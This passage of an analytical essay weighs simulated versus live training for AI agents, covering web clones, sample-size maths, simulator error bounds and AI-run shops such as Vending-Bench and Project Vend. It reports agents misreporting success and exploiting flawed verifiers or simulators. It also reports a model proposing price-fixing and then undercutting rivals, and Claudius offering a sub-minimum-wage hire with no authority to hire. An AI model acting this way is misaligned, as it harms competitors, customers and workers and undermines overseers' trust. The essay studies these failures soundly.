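The training method may have done more harm than the variation. Training on 25,000 ordinary examples also made the model worse, and both runs used imitation and adjusted only 0.042% of its parameters. A related model, GTA1, was made by training UI-TARS-1.5 further with reinforcement learning. When instructions described elements by position, such as "the button above X", GTA1 found 65.8% of them and UI-TARS-1.5 found 35.0%. GTA1 also learned from different data, so this is only weak evidence that reinforcement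 learning teaches layout better than imitation does.

Variation also adds work, because someone has to check that every combination works, and DigiWorld has more than 8,000 per scenario. Training can use a sample of them, but the combinations cover only the kinds of variation that the developer thought to include.

### Practising on the live web

Training on real websites removes the need to guess what will vary. Yue argues in *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use* that cloned sites leave out the properties that make the live web hard. Yue's company, Browser Use, builds its training tasks from requests its users have given to agents, so the tasks also reflect what people want done.

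Most of these requests are unusable. An automated filter keeps about 13% of the sampled tasks, and further checks for personal data and difficulty leave about 5% of the original sample. The company drops purchases and other irreversible actions because it can't repeat them on every run, although these are among the tasks where mistakes matter most. Many other tasks were once possible but are now out of date.

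Without access to a site's database, grading is difficult too. Browser Use first had a judge read one attempt at a time and update a marking guide for the task. If an agent wrongly stated that a page had seven listings, the judge could record this as a fact and then mark correct answers wrong in later attempts. On hard tasks, the judge was still changing the guide 59% of the time in the ninth round. The company now collects 18 attempts at each task from nine models and has an agent compare them and check the facts on the live site. This makes grading much more consistent, but it takes far more work than comparing two copies of a database.

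Yue explains how to build these tasks but gives no results for a model trained on them, so the case for live practice rests mainly on what clones leave out. The AI researcher Herbie Bradley thinks people underestimate the work needed to get from an agent that works in a simulator to one that works reliably on real software. StressWeb gives this view some support, because agents that wrongly report success need constant checking.

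A clone may still be useful if it teaches the basics cheaply and leaves only the remaining skills for expensive live practice. In the WeChat experiment, the agent learned at least as much from the imitations as from the live apps. The imitations also responded about ten times as fast and, by the researchers' estimate, saved more than $28,000 on each pass through the training tasks.

Models can also learn skills from clones that they can't learn on the open web. An earlier model by Awadallah and colleagues, trained only on public websites, completed 18.8% of tasks in clones of email, calendars and other services that normally require a login. A newer model, whose training included those clones, completed 71.8%. Some of the improvement came from a better base model, but public websites had clearly been poor preparation for these tasks. In the newer model's training data, 60% of the examples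 came from the live web and about 13% from clones.

Neither project trained an agent first in clones and then on live sites to measure how much the clones reduced the need for live practice. That experiment would best test the reply to Bradley.

### Gaps that better engineering can close

A developer can close a gap between a simulator and live software once somebody has noticed it and can describe it in code. Failures on live sites show developers what to add next, such as a missing guest control, a second colour scheme, a login page or a payment that times out. These are all ordinary software, and coding agents are increasingly able to build them.

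It is harder to prepare agents for future redesigns, because nobody can copy a page that doesn't exist yet. Training on broad variation should help, but only tests on unfamiliar software can show whether it has. *CUA-Lite* (2026), a platform with more than 30,000 practice tasks, lacks such tests. It runs WebVoyager on offline copies of the sites and tests its desktop and mobile agents on the applications they trained on. The paper acknowledges that the results don't measure performance on live sites or show transfer to new applications.

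When a live site blocks automated visitors, an agent needs the site owner's permission, which a better clone can't provide. An ordinary clone also can't reproduce other people's reactions. For example, a copy of a lodging site can store the agent's message to a landlord, but the developer has to invent the landlord's reply.

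## Why real-world outcomes teach slowly and are hard to simulate

A developer who wants a landlord's reply to an agent's message could send it to a real landlord and wait, or write a program that answers as a landlord might. Running a company or a campaign involves thousands of exchanges like this. Real customers and voters respond slowly, and nobody can reset them to their earlier state. Simulated ones respond at once, but an agent may learn to win over simulated people who don't behave like real ones.

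Mass practice requires solving only one of these problems. A model that could learn from a few real outcomes wouldn't need a simulator, and a faithful simulator would make up for the scarcity of real outcomes.

### How many trials a small improvement takes

Suppose that 10% of attempts at some task succeed, and a new strategy raises this to 12%. To detect the improvement, a developer tries both strategies many times and compares the results. The usual standards allow a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and require an 80% chance of noticing a real one. Each strategy then needs about

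*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

attempts, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. Here *n* is about 3,800, or roughly 7,700 attempts for both strategies.

With 1,000 clones and five-minute tasks, 7,700 attempts take about 40 minutes. If each attempt were a company that took five years to succeed or fail, an investor who founded 100 a year would need 77 years just to start them all. If each attempt were a Senate campaign, with one participating candidate in each of the 35 races held every two years, the experiment would last about 440 years.

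Larger improvements are much easier to detect. It takes about 200 attempts per strategy to distinguish a 10% success rate from 20%, and fewer than 20 to distinguish 10% from 50%. A founder can therefore learn from one or two disasters that running out of cash is fatal. A learner can also act before reaching 5% significance by favouring whichever strategy looks better and correcting itself later, but this doesn't add to the evidence in each outcome.

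Some outcomes contain more evidence than a pass or fail. Lyndon Johnson won the 1948 run-off by 87 votes, so if 44 voters had switched sides, a pass/fail reward would have discouraged everything the campaign did instead of reinforcing it. A reward based on vote share would hardly have changed. Early measures such as weekly sales also help, but they can mislead, because a discount may raise this week's sales and reduce the year's profit.

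Running more trials at once doesn't remove the delay. A full *CUA-Gym* run updates its model 1,000 times, and each update uses attempts by the model that the previous update produced. If each batch took five years to return results, the run would take 5,000 years, no matter how many companies each batch included.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) illustrates this limit with a two-state world. The first state gives no reward, but at each step there is a small chance Δ of moving to the second, which gives high reward forever. Even an agent that knows all of this has to wait about 1/Δ steps for the high reward to begin, so no learning algorithm can shorten the wait.

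Old results also become less relevant as the world changes. *Position* (2026), which argues that many deployed reinforcement learning systems should keep learning, lists market shifts, new regulations and changing preferences among the causes of such change. If Senate results stayed relevant for ten years, there would be about 175 races to learn from. With half the candidates using each strategy, the comparison could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as a 50% chance of winning against 70%. Waiting longer wouldn't help, because old races would go out of date as fast as new ones arrived.

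### Learning without resets

Roboticists have studied learning without resets for years, because in a real laboratory somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these resets matter by training two robot models to place objects on receptacles in a simulator, where resets could be controlled exactly. Each task allowed 80 steps. In some runs the simulator reset the scene before every task, and in others the robot started with the scene as the previous task had left it.

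| Scene reset | OpenVLA success | SpatialVLA success |
|---|---|---|
| Before every task | 65% | 65% |
| Every 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| Every 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

Without frequent resets, objects drifted across the table until some fell off or ended up out of reach. The robot then couldn't succeed, so every attempt earned zero reward and gave it nothing to learn from.

Returning only the robot's arm to its usual starting position was a partial remedy that needed no human help. It raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points when the scene was reset every four tasks, and by 10 points when it was reset every 32. The researchers then added a rule that reset the scene whenever an object became unreachable. At the longest interval, this raised the success rate from 14% to 64%. The rule also worked best when every method had the same budget of 1,000 resets, so its advantage didn't come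 from resetting more often.

Robots can sometimes do the tidying themselves. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes earlier systems that learned to undo their own actions, or practised tasks in an order where each one set up the next. But when Wu and colleagues tried two such methods, neither helped. Tidying was as hard to learn as the original tasks, and the robot could still get stuck while practising it.

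Models trained with a reset every four tasks coped better with untidy scenes than models reset before every task. When objects overlapped or nearly touched, SpatialVLA succeeded 64.3% of the time with the less frequent resets, compared with 55.2% otherwise. An agent can therefore learn from a continuous stream of experience, and may become more robust by doing so, provided that something intervenes when it reaches a state it can't recover from.

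If an agent's company goes bankrupt, the agent can't continue, and nobody can undo the bankruptcy. A developer could found another company, but it would cost money and the market would be different.

An agent can provably learn without resets, but the proof relies on assumptions that a company doesn't meet. Kearns and Singh's algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Once it has enough data on some states, it either collects the best reward available among them or heads for a state where it needs more data. The number of steps it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and the horizon. The proof assumes that the rules of the world stay fixed and that the agent can recognise a state when it returns. The main version also assumes that no mistake can do permanent damage. Even under these assumptions, doubling the horizon multiplies the required number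 of visits to each state by at least 16, and a company may never be in exactly the same state twice.

### How errors in a simulator add up

The same paper by Kearns and Singh contains the simulation lemma, the best-known result on how accurate a simulator has to be. It shows that if a simulator's probabilities and rewards are close enough to the real ones, any policy will earn nearly the same reward in both. The required accuracy rises steeply with the horizon. In the original version, doubling the number of steps requires every probability to be about four times as accurate.

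A simpler form follows from Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Let ε be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts in the wrong place at any step. If 30% of real customers accept an offer and the simulator has 30.1% accept it, ε is 0.001 for that step. After *H* steps, the simulated and real situations still overlap by at least (1 − ε)^*H*. If the only reward comes at the end and lies between 0 and 1, then for any policy

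|*V*_real − *V*_sim| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^*H* ≤ *H*ε

where *V* is the average reward. With ε = 0.001, a task of 50 clicks has an error of at most 5%. For 5,000 decisions, *H*ε is 5, which guarantees nothing about a reward that can't exceed 1. The tighter formula gives 99.3%, which is almost as useless.

A developer usually wants to know how much performance is lost by choosing the policy that looks best in the simulator instead of the one that is truly best. Lobel and Parr show that this loss can be up to twice as large as the error for a single policy, because the simulator may overrate one policy and underrate the other. For 50 clicks, the limit is then about 10%.

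These figures describe the worst case. To produce it, Lobel and Parr construct a world in which a good state lasts forever, and a simulator in which every step carries a small risk of falling permanently into a bad one. The simulator's errors all push the result in the same direction, and none is corrected. In a real simulator, many errors will cancel out or not affect the result. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) also gives a version of the lemma that averages the errors over the situations the policy visits, so errors elsewhere don't count.

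Training can make the errors worse, though, because it changes which situations the policy visits. If simulated customers are slightly too willing to pay for late deliveries, an agent that tries thousands of strategies will probably discover this and base its business on it. Agents exploit faulty verifiers in the same way, but here the fault is in the simulated customers.

Using fewer, larger steps doesn't avoid the problem. A simulator could treat five years of a company as 20 quarterly decisions instead of 5,000 smaller ones. To guarantee an error below 5%, it could put about 0.26% of the probability on the wrong outcomes each quarter, compared with 0.001% for each smaller decision. But predicting a whole quarter that accurately is hardly easier than meeting the stricter limit for one small decision.

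A developer building a software clone can often specify exactly what a button does, but must observe real customers to estimate how likely they are to accept an offer. Measuring a rate near 30% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 210,000 customers. Building the simulator can therefore require the data it was meant to replace. A large online shop can collect that much data, but a company cannot do so for a decision it makes only once.

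### When people react to the policy

Even accurate measurements can go out of date once an agent acts on them. Suppose a shop has years of records showing how many people buy coats in October. An agent trained on these records finds that a sale every November would bring in extra customers. After a year or two of sales, the October customers learn to wait for November. The economist Robert Lucas made the same point about government policy in 1976, arguing that a pattern observed under one policy may disappear under another because people adjust to the new policy. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

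Machine learning researchers call a similar effect performative prediction, after *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues. For example, a traffic forecast that describes a road as empty can send drivers onto it. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines agents that change their environment in this way. In an ordinary simulator, the chance of each next state depends on the current state and action, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). For these agents, it also depends on the whole policy, *P*_π(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), and the rewards may too. A developer could restore the ordinary form by including in *s* everything that customers and rivals know and expect, but nobody can observe all of that.

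A prediction can come true even when people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, traces the question back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the events it predicted. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that at least one forecast will still come true, as long as the result changes smoothly with the forecast. For example, if voters favour the underdog, a candidate's vote share might be 60% minus a fifth of the published forecast. A forecast of 60% would then produce a result of 48%, but a forecast of 50% would produce exactly 50%.

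To find it, the forecaster needs to know how voters react, and past data may not show this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish a stable model, which looks best on the data that its own use produces, from an optimal one, which does best after people react to it. A company that keeps retraining on its own sales may settle on a stable strategy and not notice that a different one might earn far more, because it has no records of how customers would respond to something it never tried.

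Competitors react too. In the published conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, discuss whether "running a company successfully" is a fixed skill. Narayanan points out that success means having an edge over others, and an AI can't have an edge if every rival uses the same one. Cotra agrees that the standard would keep rising, but expects that people without AI advice would still fall behind.

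Simulated training can work even when opponents react to the agent. Programs have mastered chess and Go by playing against copies of themselves, because the rules are known and the winner is clear. Copies of an agent could likewise act as rival companies, but they couldn't replace the customers, whose preferences decide which company wins.

### Language models as simulated people

Developers now often use language models to play the customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. First 451 people played the customer, then 31 models did. On the paper's realism index, which runs from 0 to 100, people scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best model scored 76.0.

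The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to adapt without objecting. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, and four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people scored 67.2 or lower. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several other studies that found role-playing models too predictable and cooperative.

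The index may exaggerate the problem for training, because much of it measures style. When Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rate with the most accurate simulated customers differed from its rate with people by about 10 percentage points on average. Its rates with different groups of people differed by about 8 points. The best simulated customers may therefore be nearly good enough for judging whether an agent can change a flight.

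But these customers, even those played by people, had instructions that specified what they wanted. A simulated voter or buyer would also have to form a preference, which is what a campaign or company most needs to predict.

### Data that do not exist yet

Reed doubts that any simulation could solve this, because the necessary data don't exist until people respond to a real offer. Reed calls the point Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring together knowledge no central planner has.

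Reed also doesn't think existing text can fill the gap. Most writing about a task describes it or gives advice, whereas source code is the work a programmer produces. He imagines how slowly AI coding would have progressed if the internet had never existed, and thinks most other skills are in that position now.

Patel's remedy, greater sample efficiency, cannot help when there are no relevant outcomes to learn from. If today's models need *n* informative outcomes to learn a skill, a learner that is *k* times as efficient still needs *n*/*k*, which is above zero however large *k* is.

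Reed and Patel disagree less than they seem to. Reed's figure of zero applies to a model that has not been deployed. Once customers start responding to the model, the figure is no longer zero and efficiency begins to matter, as Patel says. Even before deployment, zero is too low for many markets. People who buy a new kettle resemble those who bought the last one, so past sales are a useful guide. Reed's claim is much stronger for a product or campaign unlike any before it, and he describes this part of his argument as speculative.

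Patel's remedy has a limit. No learner, however efficient, can reliably distinguish a 10% success rate from 12% using only a few dozen wins and losses. Luck in the outcomes causes this uncertainty, so a better algorithm can't remove it. A more efficient learner has to use the rest of what it observes, such as a customer's reason for leaving or the question that a voter keeps asking. People do this constantly. For example, a manager who loses an important client tries to find out why without waiting to lose more.

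### Real platforms in place of simulators

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, propose training agents on real commercial platforms, rebuilt to give stable, checkable responses. Such platforms quickly produce large numbers of real outcomes, such as whether a payment clears or a parcel arrives. They estimate from Stripe's published figures that the payments company alone settles between one million and ten million payments a day.

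Their main argument is about long tasks. If a platform responds correctly with probability δ at each step, they put the chance of completing *k* steps at δ^*k* at most. With δ = 0.9, an agent would complete a six-step purchase at most 53% of the time and a ten-step one at most 35%.

The formula assumes that each step fails independently, but real failures often cluster. Suppose half of all sessions run perfectly, while in the other half each response is correct 80% of the time. Average accuracy is still 90%, but an agent would complete ten steps in 55% of sessions. It would complete 50 steps in 50% of sessions, while the formula gives 0.5%. Ding and Wang acknowledge that clustered failures can raise the success rate above the product, so δ^*k* isn't an upper limit in general.

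Retries also help. If steps succeed or fail independently and the agent can try each one twice, its success rate over ten steps rises from 35% to 90%. Ding and Wang reply that time, cost and rate limits allow few retries, and that some steps, such as a public announcement, can't be repeated.

Despite the paper's subtitle, *Why Agentic AI Needs Deterministic Environments*, δ measures correctness rather than repeatability, so a platform that always returned the same wrong price would score zero. The argument therefore supports reliable platforms, but it doesn't show that agents need the exact repeatability that makes rollouts comparable. The paper also contrasts exponential gains from better environments with "at best linear" gains from more robust models. But if the agent acts correctly with probability *q* at each step, the formula becomes (δ*q*)^*k*, and a given percentage improvement in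 *q* has the same effect as one in δ.

Ding and Wang propose a good experiment to train matched models on real platform data, simulations and self-generated data, but they report no results from it. Both work at Alibaba, which runs commercial platforms of the kind they favour. Their proposal could still be useful for purchasing and similar tasks with quick results, but a cleared payment doesn't show whether the company needed what the agent bought.

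### Do people learn these skills from outcomes?

A politician might fight ten elections in a lifetime, and a founder might start three or four companies. Given the trial counts above, neither could learn much from wins and losses alone. Yet some politicians and founders seem very good at their work, which raises the question of where their skill comes from.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein addressed a general form of this question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Klein for studying experts, such as fire commanders, who often judge well under pressure. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had long practice in it with good feedback. Feeling confident is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

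Firefighters often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts generally don't. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to be good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without washing in between, which spread the disease and produced cases that appeared to confirm the doctor's skill.

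By these standards, the final results of companies and campaigns are hard to learn from. Some admired founders and strategists may have just been lucky. But both jobs include many smaller tasks with much quicker feedback. A candidate can see within minutes whether a story holds a crowd's attention, and a manager may know within weeks whether a new employee can do the work. Kahneman and Klein note that professionals are often expert at some of their tasks but not others.

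People probably learn to win elections from quick feedback, colleagues and general knowledge, rather than from a handful of results. If so, they aren't proof that an efficient learner can learn from so few results, which weakens one reason for expecting greater sample efficiency to be enough. A model could use the same sources as people, and might practise some of the smaller tasks in a simulator. Choosing the overall strategy may be a skill that neither people nor models can learn reliably from results.

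### Five tasks compared

The skills on Patel's list differ in how closely they resemble software tasks. Trading is the closest, because results can arrive within seconds and a developer can replay past prices, although those prices won't respond to the agent's own trades. Courts hear many similar cases at once, but a lawyer can't argue the same case a thousand times to see which argument works. Companies and elections are the hardest to practise. The entries below are rough judgements. Trial counts refer to real attempts, except for the app task.

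| Task | Reset | Copies | Delay | Number of trials | Reacting opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App task in a clone | Exact | Thousands | Minutes | Millions | Usually none |
| Trading | No | Many trades at once, but in one shared market | Seconds to years | Thousands or more for short-term trades, few for long-term ones | Yes, and they may copy a strategy that works |
| Court case | No | None of the same case | Months to years | Many similar cases across a legal system, far fewer per lawyer | Yes, the other side's lawyers |
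| Company | No | None | Years | A few per founder, more for a large investor | Yes, competitors, while customers also adapt |
| Senate election | No | None | Months to two years | About 35 races every two years | Yes, the rival campaign |

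## Running a company

A developer can't copy a whole company, but much of the work inside one resembles the software tasks that agents already practise in clones. The parts of a company's work differ in how much a program can check and how much the developer would have to guess about other people.

| Part of the job | What a program can check | What the developer must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Whether the accounts match the invoices | Very little |
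| Writing software | Whether it passes its tests | Whether anyone will use it |
| Scheduling staff | Whether every shift is covered | Who will turn up |
| Ordering stock | Whether the order fits the forecast and budget | How much customers will buy |
| Negotiating | The price agreed | How the other side reacts |
| Hiring | Whether the candidate meets the stated requirements | How well the person will work |
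| Choosing what to sell | Almost nothing | Whether people will want it |

This suggests an objection to Patel's argument. If a company is only a bundle of tasks, and most of them are farmable, an agent might learn to run one without rehearsing a whole business. The objection depends on how much the tasks in the lower rows matter and whether doing each task well adds up to running the company well. Some of the best evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that has put AI agents in charge of simulated businesses and then real ones.

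### A simulated vending machine

In Andon Labs' simulator, Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending machine business. Petersson (2026), in *Vending-Bench*, a talk by one of the company's founders, explains that they wanted to test whether a model could keep making coherent decisions over a long period. The second version, as Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes it, covers a simulated year:

1. The agent looks for suppliers and negotiates with them. Some try to cheat it, and some deliveries arrive late or not at all.
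2. It stocks the machine and sets the prices.
3. The simulator works out each day's sales and charges a daily fee. Some customers demand refunds.
4. The agent reviews the results, reorders and adjusts its prices.
5. At the end of the year, its score is the money it has left. The published figure for each model is an average over five runs.

Sales depend on price, day, season and weather, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unsigned summary. The agent can keep only about 69,000 tokens in context, so it has to write itself notes and reminders.

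Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the company's founders, described the customers of the original version in a 2025 paper. A language model supplies three numbers for each product: a usual price *p*₀, the daily sales *b* at that price, and a sensitivity to price *e*. Leaving out chance and the effect of variety, expected sales at price *p* are roughly

*b* × [1 + *e* × (*p* − *p*₀)/*p*₀] × *m*

where *m* adjusts for the day, season and weather. Suppose a drink costs the agent $1.50 and normally sells for $2, with ten sales a day and *e* = −1.5. Raising the price by 20%, to $2.40, reduces sales by 30%, to seven a day. Daily profit still rises, from $5 to $6.30. But if *e* were −3, sales would drop to four and profit to $3.60. An agent could discover the best price very efficiently by trying many prices in many copies of the simulator. It would be the best price for customers whose tastes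 a language model had made up.

Scores have risen quickly. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with roughly $8,000, according to Futurism. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that by August Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 in a version with three competing machines, though the two versions are not directly comparable. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the standard version, so models still have plenty of room to improve.

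The competition also shows what an agent might learn if profit were its only reward. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all three models charge at least $2.15 for drinks they were buying at $1.50. When the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14, which could win it their customers, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Agreeing on prices with competitors is illegal in the United States, but the score measures only money. A developer who trained agents on that score would need to add penalties for conduct that a real company could be prosecuted for.

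Vending-Bench could be used for training, since it can be restarted, run in many copies and scored automatically. The main practical problem is the length of each attempt. According to the unsigned summary, one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens, so a group of 16 attempts would take about 1 to 1.6 billion tokens. The final balance gives more information than a pass or fail, and a developer could get earlier feedback by comparing weekly profits or branching from saved states. But Andon Labs presents Vending-Bench as a test of existing models, so the rising scores don't show how much a model would improve by training in it.

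### Real shops

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on this first phase, concluded that "we would not hire Claudius."

The second phase went much better. By December 2025 loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, and the business had opened machines in New York and London. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on this phase, lists changes including newer models, clearer instructions and better tools, such as a stock system that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most useful was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before promising anything to a customer. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. That agent approved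 lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

It's hard to say what produced the improvement, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, and employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Petersson says that people couldn't do much better than the office machine. That may be right for an office full of friendly customers. But when Wall Street Journal reporters were the customers, an agent that started with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

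Two larger businesses followed in 2026. One was Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for it and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and chooses the stock, prices, opening hours and staff. Soon after the shop opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*).

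Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, a German report from September, says that after about four months the shop had taken around $25,000 from 800 sales but spent $26,000 on AI computing alone. About $62,000 of the original money was left. If the computing bill came out of the same account, the shop would have been about $12,000 down even if computing had been free. Part of that loss would have been the cost of opening.

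The other business is a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, manages human baristas. The café opened in mid-April with just over $21,000. Within about a month it had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left, although The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) notes that much of the spending was on one-time setup. In November, long after setup, the café was still losing money. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the AI bill matched or exceeded the takings, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

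The agents' particular mistakes are more informative than their total losses. These losses don't show that a person would have done better, because new shops often lose money at first and Andon Labs didn't open a second shop with the same budget and a human manager. The computing bills may also shrink as models become cheaper.

### Mistakes outside the simulator

An agent in Vending-Bench has no employees to manage, no permits to obtain and no minimum wage to pay. Some of the worst mistakes in the real shops involved these things. Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. It and the chief executive agent were ready to agree in advance on a price for a large purchase of onions in January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius also accepted one employee's unsupported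 claim about a vote and announced that a colleague had become the company's chief executive.

Luna never obtained permits for the San Francisco shop's awning and sign. Its original plan was to have no price tags, so that customers would have to ring up and ask about every item, but the staff ignored this and labelled the goods. Mona did get a permit for outdoor seating, and it arranged electricity, internet and accounts with wholesalers (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). It then ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded (Andon Labs, quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

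Developers can add many of these problems to a simulator once they know about them. A program can easily check a wage against the legal minimum, or an ingredient against a list of kitchen equipment. Andon Labs drew on experience with real machines for the second version of Vending-Bench, which added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands.

Other mistakes were of a kind the simulator already tests. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and repeatedly bought too much or too little bread. An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited context window, since Mona forgot earlier orders once they were no longer in it. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people made the final decision. Training in even a crude simulated business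 might help, because an agent that forgot its orders or policies would earn less.

Anthropic suspects that much of Claudius's generosity came instead from the model's training to be helpful, which made it tend to treat customers as a kind friend would. Practice with simulated customers might correct this, but only if some of them pushed as hard and as inventively as Anthropic's staff did. The simulated customers in the previous section were mostly too polite to provide that practice.

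All these shops used general-purpose models. Anthropic says it didn't train one specifically as a shopkeeper, so Project Vend can't show whether simulated practice improves a real business. To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of a model in Vending-Bench, leave another untrained, and have each run a set of identical vending machines in similar offices. Each copy would need many machines, because one popular location could easily hide the effect of training.

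### What games and past success reveal about people

Business schools have used simulated companies for decades, and their students' later careers offer some indirect evidence. In *The External Validity of a Business Management Game* (1986), Joseph Wolfe and Richard Roberts followed students for five years after they played such a game. Students who did well in it tended to do better on some measures of career success.

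This suggests that a game can measure something relevant to real management, but not that playing it makes anyone a better manager. Capable, hard-working students would probably do well in both the game and their careers even if the game taught them nothing. The study also measured careers rather than company profits. Similarly, Vending-Bench could turn out to be a useful test for developers without being useful for training.

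Founders who start several companies provide evidence from real outcomes. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (Paul Gompers, Anna Kovner and colleagues, 2010) studied founders backed by venture capital and counted a company as a success if it went public. First-time founders succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 20% for founders who had failed before and 30% for founders who had succeeded before.

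A simple calculation helps separate skill from learning. Suppose 1,000 founders each start two companies, their abilities never change, and they learn nothing from the first attempt. If 180 succeed and 820 fail in the first round, about 180 should succeed in the second. If 30% of the earlier winners succeed again, they account for 54 of the second-round successes. The other 126 come from the 820 who failed, a success rate of about 15%. The actual rate for founders who had failed was 20%.

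The extra five points could come from learning, but investors probably also choose the more promising of the failed founders to back again. The higher success rate of previous winners, still only 30%, also has more than one explanation, because a founder who has taken one company public finds it easier to attract money, staff and customers, whatever their skill. Success therefore seems to depend partly on lasting differences between founders, while the evidence that they learn much from a single failure is weak.

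### What remains after the routine work

Backlund has run something like an informal test of the decomposition argument. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, a trade article written when Andon Market had made about $2,000 in sales, quotes him saying that Luna "can do all of those tasks individually". He suspected that turning a profit needed something "more strategic".

This is too generous, since Luna later failed at some of the individual tasks too. The attendance problem shows another weakness in the argument. Luna could write a policy, issue warnings and arrange training, but it didn't connect the policy with the worker's repeated lateness until somebody prompted it. An agent that had practised each of these tasks separately could still make the same mistake, because the hard part was remembering one task while doing another months later. Practising whole simulated businesses teaches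 this better than practising isolated tasks.

Better routine work can make a large difference to a company that already has customers. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of Indian textile plants free advice on practices such as quality control and stock management. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. This strongly supports the objection to Patel, because much of that work is keeping records, following procedures and noticing problems early. Agents could plausibly learn all of these in simulators, and the improvement in Project Vend came partly from similar procedures.

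The textile plants, however, already made something that people bought. If the Stockholm café made ten sales a day at $10 each and spent nothing on ingredients, it would still take in only $100, which would probably not pay one barista for a full day. Even perfect bookkeeping and stock control couldn't make it profitable. It needs more customers or a different kind of business, perhaps in a different place.

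What company a founder starts, and when, can greatly affect whether it succeeds. Gompers and colleagues found that 52% of the venture-backed computer companies founded in 1983 eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. The founders of 1985 were probably not much worse at scheduling and accounts, but they entered the market at a worse time, and more practice at those routine tasks would not have changed that.

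Companies can make some of these choices more like farmable tasks. An online shop can show two prices to thousands of visitors and compare the sales within a day. A founder can take advance orders for a product before building it. Both methods replace one slow, expensive outcome with many quick ones, and work best for a company that already has plenty of visitors. They are less useful for deciding whether to open a factory or enter a new country. Negotiations are even harder to practise this way because they leave few usable records. As Reed puts it, "there is no Github for closing a Series B", meaning a large early round of investment.

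Andon Labs is trying to turn the operating histories of its real businesses into repeatable tests. A developer could restore the café's records to the morning of the egg order, let many agents place that order, and mark down any that bought food the kitchen couldn't cook. This would provide exact resets and realistic details. But if an agent sold something else or moved the café, the records wouldn't show how customers would have responded, so the developer would have to invent their response or run another café to observe it.

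More shops would supply more of these responses, and Reed suggests that AI companies may end up running businesses themselves to get them, taking over one industry at a time. Sales are still small. By August 2025, the seven real vending machines covered in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had sold just over $14,000 worth of goods in total, about $2,000 each.

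## Winning elections

A campaign can find out within minutes whether a conversation changed someone's mind, but it finds out whether it won only once, months later. Most experiments on AI in politics measure single conversations, which can almost be repeated and scored at the scale needed to train an agent.

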